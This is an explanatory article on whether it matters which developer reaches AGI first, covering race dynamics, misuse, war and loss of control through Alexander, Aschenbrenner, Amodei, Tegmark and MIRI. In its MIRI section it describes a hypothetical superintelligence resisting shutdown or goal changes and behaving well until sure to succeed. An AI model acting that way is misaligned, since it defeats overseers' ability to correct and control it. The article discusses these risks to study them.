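# Whether the developer who reaches AGI first determines the risk of catastrophe

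## What the question means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as the most capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies have made building it their stated goal, and American politicians often describe the effort as a race with China. People who fear that AGI could lead to a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction, have long disagreed about how much the risk depends on which company or state builds it first. Some expect far less danger if a responsible developer wins than if one of its rivals does. Others think the winner's identity makes little difference, for several separate reasons.

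The disagreement was already present at the founding of OpenAI. Its backers, among them Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced it in December 2015 as a non-commercial research venture that would, as Fortune (2015) put it, tip the scale in favour of humans. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and that everyone would be able to use it. Levy asked whether OpenAI would then be empowering him if he were "Dr. Evil". Musk, who was also being interviewed, said that the founders had debated the point quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the few who are not, and that many AIs would probably contain the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, which might go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands with nothing to counteract it.

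The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* that both sides of this conversation had skipped the question of whether anyone could control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. They were talking about who would "use" one as if it were a microwave. Alexander wrote that if Dr. Evil turned out to have usable control over the first superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because we have no right to expect that anyone will have such control.

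In place of Dr. Evil, Alexander proposed two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and he is willing to test his system for as long as it takes to be confident in it. Dr. Amoral has no particular wish to hurt anyone, but he doesn't worry about control and wants to finish first. Skipping years of testing is faster, so Dr. Amoral would win any fair contest. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him an unfair advantage, but open publication removes that advantage. Dr. Good works out the principles and publishes them while holding off on building the dangerous system. Dr. Amoral then downloads his findings and builds and runs the system, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everybody.

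### The two conditions behind Alexander's answer

Alexander stated two conditions on which his conclusion depends. The first is a fast takeoff, or "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from unimpressive to overwhelming in a very short time. In his illustration, an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. He argued partly from evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, while those hominids' descendants needed only tens of thousands of years to reach nuclear weapons. On this reading, small differences in underlying ability can have enormous effects. More recent writers tend to argue from AI research itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems help with AI engineering, which yields systems that are better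 at it, and so on. Rapid progress of this kind is usually called an intelligence explosion. They add that sceptics expect procurement, production and practical adoption to slow things down considerably.

The other condition is a hard control problem. When Google Maps sends a driver towards a cliff, Google patches the program. An AI more capable than its makers might have a goal just as perverse and might also try to prevent the patch. Alexander thought early testing would not necessarily help, because a system that behaves well at the level of a cow would have many more ways to cause trouble at a superhuman level. Preventing this is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Alignment in this sense does not depend on whether those intentions are good, so a perfectly aligned AI would faithfully serve a malicious developer.

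The outcome depends on whether Dr. Good or Dr. Amoral finishes first only if takeoff is fast and control is hard. If progress is slow, Alexander conceded, the world will probably contain many AIs of roughly equal ability that people can adjust until they cooperate, and the worry is then who controls them. He thought OpenAI's plan made most sense in this case. If progress is fast but control is easy, the danger is again Dr. Evil, whose AI could outgrow the American military before the government noticed and still obey him, so nobody should hand him the research. Alexander said almost nothing about the case where progress is slow and control stays hard, because he assumed people would have time to fix things. That assumption may be too generous, since a world could have plenty of time and many competing AIs and still not know how to align any of them.

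He also assumed that Dr. Good's testing works. If no amount of care would be enough, Dr. Good reaches the same outcome as Dr. Amoral, only later. And he judged that a world ruled by Google's Larry Page would be regrettable, but much less bad than the probable destruction of humanity. The people he was answering have weighed the two differently. In a February 2023 post quoted by Fortune (2023), Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead could too. In the same article, Musk still objected to a "unipolar world" in which one company dominates AI.

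### Three routes to catastrophe

Altman's sentence refers to two of the three ways AGI might cause a catastrophe. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. This could happen without malice from any person or machine. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer on a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. The system need only pursue something, such as resources, that people also need. They also point out that training can produce strategic behaviour whether or not the system is conscious.

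Misuse is a catastrophe that people bring about through an AI system that obeys them. The culprit might be a terrorist with a new pathogen, a government that uses AI to make its rule permanent, or the developer itself. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence, partly because he feared lasting totalitarian rule. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Of the three routes to catastrophe, only misuse requires a malicious person, and "malicious" is a little too strong, since it can also include someone who seizes power in the sincere belief that he will use it well.

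The remaining route to catastrophe is war between rivals, which fear alone could start. States have sometimes attacked a rival because they expected it to become unbeatable, and a rival's intelligence explosion would be a reason to expect that. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race would add to this danger. Military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each side may believe that it would win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, over which the United States and China might fight in any case. They also give reasons for doubt, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither nuclear power would lightly attack the other over data centres. But such a war could begin before anyone had built AGI, in which case there would be no winner whose character could affect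 the outcome.

Their own list of dangers includes war and loss of control, but in place of misuse it has being overtaken by a rival. Being overtaken is bad for the loser, but whether it is a catastrophe for everyone else depends on what the rival then does, which is again a question of misuse.

### How a winner could make a difference

People who say it matters which developer reaches AGI first may mean any of four things, and a good argument for one can give no support to another.

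A winner's aims are what it would do with an AGI it controlled. Its care is how much speed it gives up to avoid losing control. Dr. Evil has bad aims, and Dr. Amoral takes too little care. The two traits can vary independently. A developer with generous plans for humanity might skip testing in its hurry to carry them out, while a would-be dictator has strong reason to be careful, since a system he can't control is useless to him. So evidence of a company's good intentions is not evidence that it will avoid losing control. How much each trait matters also depends on the route to catastrophe. Aims hardly affect loss of control, because the AI is by definition not carrying them out, but in misuse they matter more than care does.

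A lead is how far a developer is ahead of the next one, measured in months of progress. It is a fact about the developer's situation, not its character, but it limits how much care the developer can take without falling behind. Rendall and colleagues note that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, and formal models of competition between developers start from that trade-off. Suppose a developer is three months ahead. It can spend up to three months on extra testing before its nearest rival draws level, and after that it has to choose between stopping its tests and losing first place. Aschenbrenner used this to argue for competing, because a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it, if necessary, to get safety right. But everyone else can reason the same way, and the result is a race, in which developers set their pace mainly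 by the wish to be first. Donald Trump put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

Finally, the outcome depends on what the winner does about later developers. Alexander's story ends when Dr. Good finishes "a good AI which protects human values", but Dr. Amoral is presumably still at work and might finish a year later. For the good outcome to last, somebody has to prevent him from building his system, teach him to build it safely, or be able to withstand it. Prevention may require a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all others. The winner might get one almost automatically in a fast takeoff, but in a slow takeoff it might have no more than a good product that worries its competitors. The power needed to stop a careless latecomer would also make a winner with bad aims very dangerous.

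It also matters whether the contest is between research teams, like Alexander's doctors, or between countries, as in Aschenbrenner's account. If the United States won, the winning company could be the most careful American one or the least careful, so wanting the United States to win doesn't settle which company one should want to win.

### What counts as being first

All of this depends on people being able to recognise when a developer has reached AGI, and in September 2026 it became clear that they could not agree on that. On 3 September OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he closed the briefing with the words quoted in that headline. OpenAI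 announced on its launch page that Astra had reached the ceiling of a test called ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%.

The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the system must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, one for each "harness", the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Much of the coverage missed this distinction. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the news site's earlier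 report, which had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

ARC Prize acknowledged that the result was strong. With the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games in its test have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it later wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

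The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the release. He found the result impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He added that, to his knowledge, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus complained that Huang had given no evidence or definition of AGI, and he now credited Astra with one or two of the ten tasks, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

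Marcus's list is open to dispute too. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it includes writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, alongside more ordinary feats such as mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. Whether that is fair depends on which humans AGI is supposed to match. Roytburg cites a definition that requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and very few well-educated adults could write the screenplay. If AGI must instead match the most capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, the screenplay is a reasonable test, and nobody has shown that Astra meets that standard.

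OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected in an interview with Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said his staff talk more about a continuous ramp towards superintelligence than about whether they have reached AGI.

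If Altman is right about the ramp, "who gets there first" must mean who first crosses a threshold that matters for catastrophe, not who first earns the label. If Brockman is also right and OpenAI won in September, its win did not end the competition. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week, Axios reported, and an analyst told Roytburg that OpenAI had not had the best model for about a year before Astra. Each route to catastrophe has its own threshold, and different developers could be first to cross each one. For loss of control, it is the first system that people could not stop if it turned against their intentions. For misuse by a winner, it is the first system that would let its owner overpower everyone else. For war, it may be only the moment when one government believes that another is about to cross one of these thresholds, whether or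 not it is.

### Four answers

Some people think a well-intentioned developer who is careful enough and has a large enough lead could avert a catastrophe that a worse developer would cause. Others think a superintelligence nobody can control would be equally deadly whoever built it. A third group blames the race itself, which they believe pushes every developer to be less careful and gives rivals reasons to attack one another, whoever is ahead. A fourth group worries more about an AGI its owner can control than one nobody can, because they think a controllable AGI would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

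## The case for getting a good developer there first

People who hope that a particular developer will reach AGI first usually give one of two reasons, and many give both. The argument from aims is that whoever controls AGI will be able to impose its will on everyone else, so the winner's aims matter a great deal. The argument from care is that somebody will build AGI soon anyway, and a developer that takes the danger seriously is less likely to lose control of it.

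### The argument from aims

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose the argument from aims, have stated it most carefully. *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs the view that a state, usually the United States, should race to AGI, using four premises: AGI is feasible soon; a state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other state is already racing, or probably will.

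The case for hurrying fails if any of its four assumptions is false. If AGI is fifty years off, a country can wait. If AGI brings wealth but no decisive advantage, the losers can catch up later and resist the winner together in the meantime. If every likely holder would use the advantage in the same way, nobody has a reason to prefer one over another. And if nobody else is trying to build AGI, a country can build it at its own pace.

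The premise about decisive advantage rests on the idea that AGI could do most of the work people now do, including research. Large numbers of such systems working together would speed up economic growth and invention, and a country far ahead in both could turn its lead into military superiority. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified to part of this in a California court in 2026. He said that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage" and would pull further and further ahead, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). But he also told the court that the winner-take-all struggle itself threatened humanity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the advantage would be decisive, but they initially assume it would be to see what follows.

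The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, each of two states gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing gets a state 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

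This is an argument from national self-interest, and China's leaders could make the same argument for China. It bears on the risk to the whole world only if a win by one country would be much better for everyone than a win by the other. Someone who favours the United States might say that a liberal democracy is less likely to abuse such power, because it would either leave other countries alone or spread democracy to them.

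### OpenAI and the fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders applied this reasoning to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before it was commonly applied to China. Their private emails became public through a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In 2016 Musk had written that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). At the trial, AP reported, he said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google because no other organisation could then match its funds, computing power or researchers.

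In an early message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman said he wanted OpenAI to be a neutral group that would turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But in 2017 the founders fell out over who would run a new version of the company. Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, and for the same reason they thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could.

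Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. They replied that the proposed structure could still leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Their reason was that Musk would choose to keep control as the company came closer to AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary", according to Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They also doubted Altman, asking whether AGI was really his "primary motivation", according to Jacobs in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails*.

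The founders were negotiating over control of a company, so each had an interest in making the others look power-hungry. Still, Brockman and Sutskever raised a serious difficulty for the argument that a developer with good aims should get there first. They judged Musk by what he might want once he had power, because they did not think his present intentions would last. By that standard, it is hard to identify a safe winner in advance, and each founder naturally favors himself. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. AP reported that the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that despite the risks he described, he was creating a company "in the exact same space".

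### The argument applied to countries

Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on aligning superhuman AI, made the fullest case for an American victory in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 work *Situational Awareness*. He began with the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's, and in a very rapid intelligence explosion a lead of a few months might be decisive. He thought even nuclear weapons would not protect the country that came second, because the leader could find its submarines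 and use swarms of tiny drones to sabotage its missiles.

Aschenbrenner then argued that a dictator could use this advantage to stay in power indefinitely. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police officers, who may one day refuse to obey. Robots programmed to obey would remove the danger of a coup, and AI systems could assess every citizen for dissent. He thought China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing its algorithms from badly guarded laboratories.

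Aschenbrenner's reason for preferring democracy is better than the usual one. He wrote that he believes in it because he does not know what the right values are, and he wants a society that can experiment and correct its mistakes. This version of the argument requires only that others can still overrule the winner, not that the winner be virtuous. But he also wrote that it will be difficult for anyone to resist the "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition, and he could only hope that America's constitutional tradition would hold. If it did not, an American victory would bring about the permanent rule he feared.

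Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in persuading people. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. His forecasts have had mixed results since. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, which matter more to this argument.

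Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion from a less military starting point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he found no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. It might do the opposite, since AI is good at propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its AI to achieve military superiority, while offering the technology's benefits to any country that supported it. More countries would join, until even the coalition's worst adversaries did better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal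 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

He wrote that the coalition's lead could be temporary. It would have to last long enough to make the bargain attractive, but the coalition would not need to conquer anybody. The magazine Current Affairs objected that he divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, while the American military he wants to strengthen takes its orders from a president whom the magazine considers an imperialist. This is a fair point against any argument that relies on a country's aims, because the argument treats the United States as a set of institutions when the winner would be whichever administration was in office.

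The American government has adopted this conclusion as official policy. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and says it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). A year earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

### The argument from care

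In 2015, while planning OpenAI, Altman wrote in an email that he had thought a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Sciencing's *The Chilling Concern Elon Musk Had About Google's Deepmind AI*). This is the basic step in the argument from care, which holds that if nobody can prevent AGI, a worried person does more good by building it than by staying out.

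Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded, is based on this step in the argument. In a 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety, Anthropic said that it needed to study the most capable models, which required an organisation that could work with them while giving priority to safety. It did not claim to know how hard alignment would be, and said that if the problem proved close to insoluble, its job would be to gather the evidence and warn the world. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic puts more weight on competition. It describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

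Neither statement requires Anthropic to be first. A company in second or third place can still study dangerous models, influence its competitors and tell governments what to look for. Amodei has said that when the company began to think about regulation, it was still unclear what form the risks would take, and detailed laws might have missed the real ones. Anthropic therefore supported rules requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and any serious incidents. A company that builds such systems knows better than an outsider what those disclosures should contain, though it also has an interest in keeping them minimal.

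Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it win large companies as customers. If caution brings in revenue, and revenue buys computing power, a careful developer need not fall behind, contrary to Alexander's assumption that Dr. Good would always be slower than Dr. Amoral. However, the customers presumably want a reliable product, and a system can be reliable in an office and still be impossible to control once it is much more capable.

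Advocates of speed add that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons: researchers who study weak systems often can't tell whether their results will hold for strong ones, and strong systems may be able to do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of about human ability and use it to align more powerful systems. If safety research can only advance as fast as the systems it studies, slowing AI development also slows safety research, and so achieves less than one might expect.

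Aschenbrenner went further in 2023 and argued that alignment was the way to win the race to AGI. He thought AI developers imagined the future as the present plus one very powerful model, and forgot that everyone else would react. He expected a sudden reaction as AGI approached, like the one to covid, which hardly anyone seemed to care about in February 2020, a few weeks before America locked down. No board or government, he argued, would let a company deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, just as no regulator would approve a drug that dangerous. Existing alignment methods rely on people to notice bad behaviour, which they cannot do when a model writes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to follow. A developer that could show convincingly that its system was safe would therefore be free to use it while its competitors waited for permission. He concluded that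 even a country that only wanted to beat China should spend much more on alignment.

This argument is attractive because it would make the careful developer the fast one too, but it depends on somebody being able to forbid deployment everywhere. A government could use an AGI for weapons research without permission, and a company could use one internally to build its successor. Aschenbrenner himself described something like this a year later, in 2024, when he wrote that if China stole an American system and applied less caution, it might go through the intelligence explosion faster and reach superintelligence first. In this later account, care is no longer a way to win, because it takes time that only a country with a lead can spare.

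Situational Awareness describes "cashing in" a lead to get safety right, which might mean delaying for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or giving a large share of computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead could wait six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind, so it would almost certainly not wait. Aschenbrenner considered a treaty to slow down "fanciful", because either side could gain too much by breaking it. He expected a deal to become possible only once it was clear that the United States was going to win. The United States could then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if China accepted rules on safety and the spread of dangerous technology. This would avoid a last-ditch Chinese attempt at sabotage.

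### Where the arguments part

The arguments from aims and from care can favour different winners. Suppose a democratic government is rushing, while an authoritarian one is terrified of losing control and tests everything. The democracy has better aims but takes less care. Which government it would be better to see win depends on whether permanent dictatorship or loss of control is more likely, and on which would be worse. Tegmark, whose objections to Amodei come below, has claimed that China's leaders seem more concerned about extinction from AI than Western leaders do. The evidence for this is disputed, but if he is right, the argument from care gives some support to China, the country Aschenbrenner most wants to defeat.

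The two arguments also support different behaviour by the same developer. It has a reason to go as fast as it can if it mainly fears a rival's aims, but to stop and test if it mainly fears losing control. Amodei's coalition must be "scaling quickly" to get its advantage, but the argument from care works only if somebody in the coalition is willing to slow down at the right moment.

Both arguments require the preferred developer to be better than whoever would otherwise win. If two companies have similar intentions and use similar safety methods, replacing one with the other changes very little, even if both are good. An additional competitor can also do harm just by competing. Suppose that each existing developer would run a 20% risk of losing control, and that a careful newcomer has a one in four chance of finishing first. The extra competition adds two percentage points to everyone's risk,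 but the newcomer's care keeps its own risk five points below the others'. The others then run a 22% risk and the newcomer 17%, so the overall risk is 20.75%, slightly higher than the 20% if the newcomer had stayed out.

If the newcomer's example and its advice to regulators take two points off the other developers' risk, the total falls to 19.25% and joining becomes worthwhile. The numbers are only an illustration, but when the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning, each point it takes off its rivals' risk lowers the total three times as much as a point off its own. Anthropic's case therefore depends more on its influence over other developers than on being first.

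The argument from care also depends on a lead, and the same months are easily counted toward both safety and military advantage. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of one to three years for military dominance, and wanted to use part of it for safety. Each month spent on testing shortens the military lead by a month. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a few months may be enough for dominance, but each month would also bring far more progress and far more that could go wrong. Aschenbrenner resolves this conflict by assuming a lead long enough for both. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that such leads last, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A performance gap doesn't translate directly into months, but such a rapid fall gives little reason to expect a two-year lead.

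A country's lead can be much longer than that of its best company. If the United States is a year ahead of China but its best company is only a month ahead of the next American one, that company can delay for only a month before it loses first place at home. To use the full year, the American companies must slow down together or someone must put them under one authority. Aschenbrenner accepted this and proposed that the government take over the leading laboratories. That would turn several short leads into one longer one, but it would also give one government the sole control over AGI that OpenAI's founders set out to prevent.

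Finally, the developer has to actually use its lead to pause. A company's managers can sincerely intend to pause and then find, when they have to decide, that the test results are ambiguous, the rival seems closer than expected and the next model is nearly ready. How developers have behaved in such situations is an empirical question, but besides good intentions, the argument from care needs a reason to expect the developer to pause when it has the most to lose by pausing.

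### Tegmark's objection and the replies

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, thinks that people planning to win the race to AGI are wrong to treat it as an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that it is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West follows Amodei's strategy, he argued, China will almost certainly do the same, both will cut corners, and whichever builds AGI first will lose control of it, whatever that side's aims.

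Tegmark challenged his opponents to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He did not accept that a company might keep such a plan secret for commercial reasons, because a company that lost the race would much rather see its competitor's AGI controlled than uncontrolled, and so would have every reason to share the plan. This is a good argument, and it also bears on Alexander's worry about openness. Although publishing ways to make AI more capable helps Dr. Amoral go faster, publishing ways to control it might make even his AI safer, if he uses them.

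Tegmark proposed "tool AI" instead of a race: AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Each country would allow any tool that met its safety standards but forbid AGI until its developer could quantify the risk, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He thought this could start without a treaty, because neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party wants to let a domestic company build something that would overthrow it. Once both had adopted such rules at home, they could press the rest of the world to follow.

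Many of the replies on the forum LessWrong accepted the danger but not the inference. One commenter, Noosphere89, suggested that Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about which disaster is more likely, permanent authoritarianism or loss of control. Another pointed out that the two probabilities are connected, because permanent human dictatorship is possible only if humans keep control of AI. Its probability is the chance of keeping control multiplied by the chance of dictatorship if they do. If both sides put that second chance at 80%, someone who is 90% sure of keeping control will put the overall chance of dictatorship at 72%, and someone who is 10% sure will put it at 8%. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether to race because they disagree about alignment, even if they agree on how likely dictatorship is when humans keep control.

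Tegmark replied that even a person who fears dictatorship far more than extinction would be crazy to build an AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. That is true if nobody else would build it. Other commenters asked what would follow if China built it anyway. One, Akash, asked what the United States should do if China was clearly rushing towards AGI with worse safety plans. Tegmark answered that China would hold back out of self-interest, which amounts to saying that this won't happen.

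A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* observed that, if a race did arise, racing could be the best choice even with a high risk of losing control. For example, suppose a controlled American AGI scores 100, loss of control scores 0, and a controlled Chinese AGI scores somewhere in between. Suppose also that China has a 30% chance of losing control if the United States stays out. If both race, the winner has a 50% chance of losing control, and if the winner keeps control, there is a 70% chance that it is the United States. Racing then has the higher expected score if a controlled Chinese AGI is worth less than about 64. An American who rates it at 90 should stay out, while one who rates it at 0, no better than extinction, should race even if racing raised the risk to 90%. This assumes that American choices don't affect China's decision. Staying out looks better if American restraint has a fair chance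 of making China hold back too.

Readers found the proposal for tool AI less persuasive than the criticism of racing. Gordon, who agreed with the criticism, objected that if a tool is any AI that people can control, Tegmark has renamed safe AI without explaining how to get it. Others doubted that a ban could last. One expected algorithms and hardware to keep improving even if every large data centre stopped growing. Within about ten years, he thought, a small private data centre could run a dangerous system, and eventually a home computer could too. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which he did not think they would do, however frightened they were.

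The dispute has since hardened into two camps. Tegmark now describes one of them as wanting to race to superintelligence "safely", because superintelligence is inevitable and had better come from their own side. Some critics reject that premise. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the inevitability of AI's present course as a story that helps the companies telling it. But a person can reject inevitability and still doubt that the race is suicidal. One of the more sympathetic replies to Tegmark came from a full-time alignment researcher who believes there are decent plans for controlling the kind of AGI that companies are likely to build. He did not think this justified rushing ahead, but he thought it made the race harder to stop, because as long as a controllable AGI seems possible, somebody will want to be the one who controls it.

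## The case that good intentions cannot help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody now has a workable plan for controlling a superintelligence, and that it therefore makes no difference who builds one first. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the technical side of alignment for two decades. They made their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in an online supplement that answers readers' questions. They answer "No" to the question "Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?"

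The book's claim is narrower than its title. According to Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, the claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques, though Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies". So the authors do not claim that nobody could ever build it safely. In *The Problem*, their institute, MIRI, expects that safe methods exist in principle but thinks finding them could easily take several generations of researchers.

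### The argument in five steps

1. Training does not let developers choose a system's goals. Engineers don't write goals into a modern AI. They run a procedure that adjusts a large neural network until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The book's supplement gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might acquire a preference for smooth arm movements, for approving looks or for bright colours, and most likely it would acquire a mixture of many such preferences. Any of them gets the barn painted. They would lead to very different behaviour in a far more capable system with other options, and the developer sees only a red barn.

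2. Most goals that a system might acquire conflict with human survival. A goal in this sense need not involve any feelings. It means only that the system keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular result, as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing towards a win. Almost any result is easier to reach with more energy, more matter and fewer competitors. People depend on the same resources, and they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. MIRI compares our position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. The builders have nothing against crabgrass, but nothing in their plans requires it to survive.

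3. Nobody could correct a superintelligence after a failure. Suppose, as MIRI does, that an AI has the goal of moving a ball up a hill. If people switch it off or give it another goal, the ball is less likely to reach the top, so those people are an obstacle in the same way that a wall is. A weak system can't do much about them. A system that out-plans humans as easily as Stockfish beats them at chess could get round them, probably after behaving well until it was sure to succeed.

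4. Engineers lack the theory to succeed at the first critical attempt. Since the first failure would also be the last, they would have to know in advance how a system's goals will change as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares use the Chernobyl disaster to show how far they are from this. The operators there had a reactor that physicists understood and a safety manual, which they neglected. AI developers have no such manual to neglect.

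5. Therefore the builder's intentions do not reach the outcome. Intentions could affect what a superintelligence does only through the goals it ends up with, which the builder did not choose and does not know how to choose. An AI's preferences, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". If a charity and a dictatorship trained the same kind of system in the same way, each would get an AI that behaved well in training and pursued something else afterwards.

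The fifth step is easier to defend for a developer's aims than for its care. A careful developer would not train its system in the same way as a careless one, since being careful means using better methods. The authors answer that no better methods exist yet, and they compare the field to alchemy. A large number of alchemists in the year 1100 might have offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, but none would have worked, however conscientious the alchemist.

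A lead would not help much either, because it gives a developer months and MIRI thinks the problem may need generations. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because very few people can tell a fatal proposal from a sound one. Somebody would have to pick out those few from among people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas, and then give them the power to reject every proposal, possibly for years.

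### What a developer could still do

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a company that builds superintelligence to cure diseases would kill everyone as surely as one that builds it to rule the world, and the second company would never gain that power. MIRI calls superintelligence "a sort of global suicide bomb" that kills its developer along with everyone else, at a time nobody can predict.

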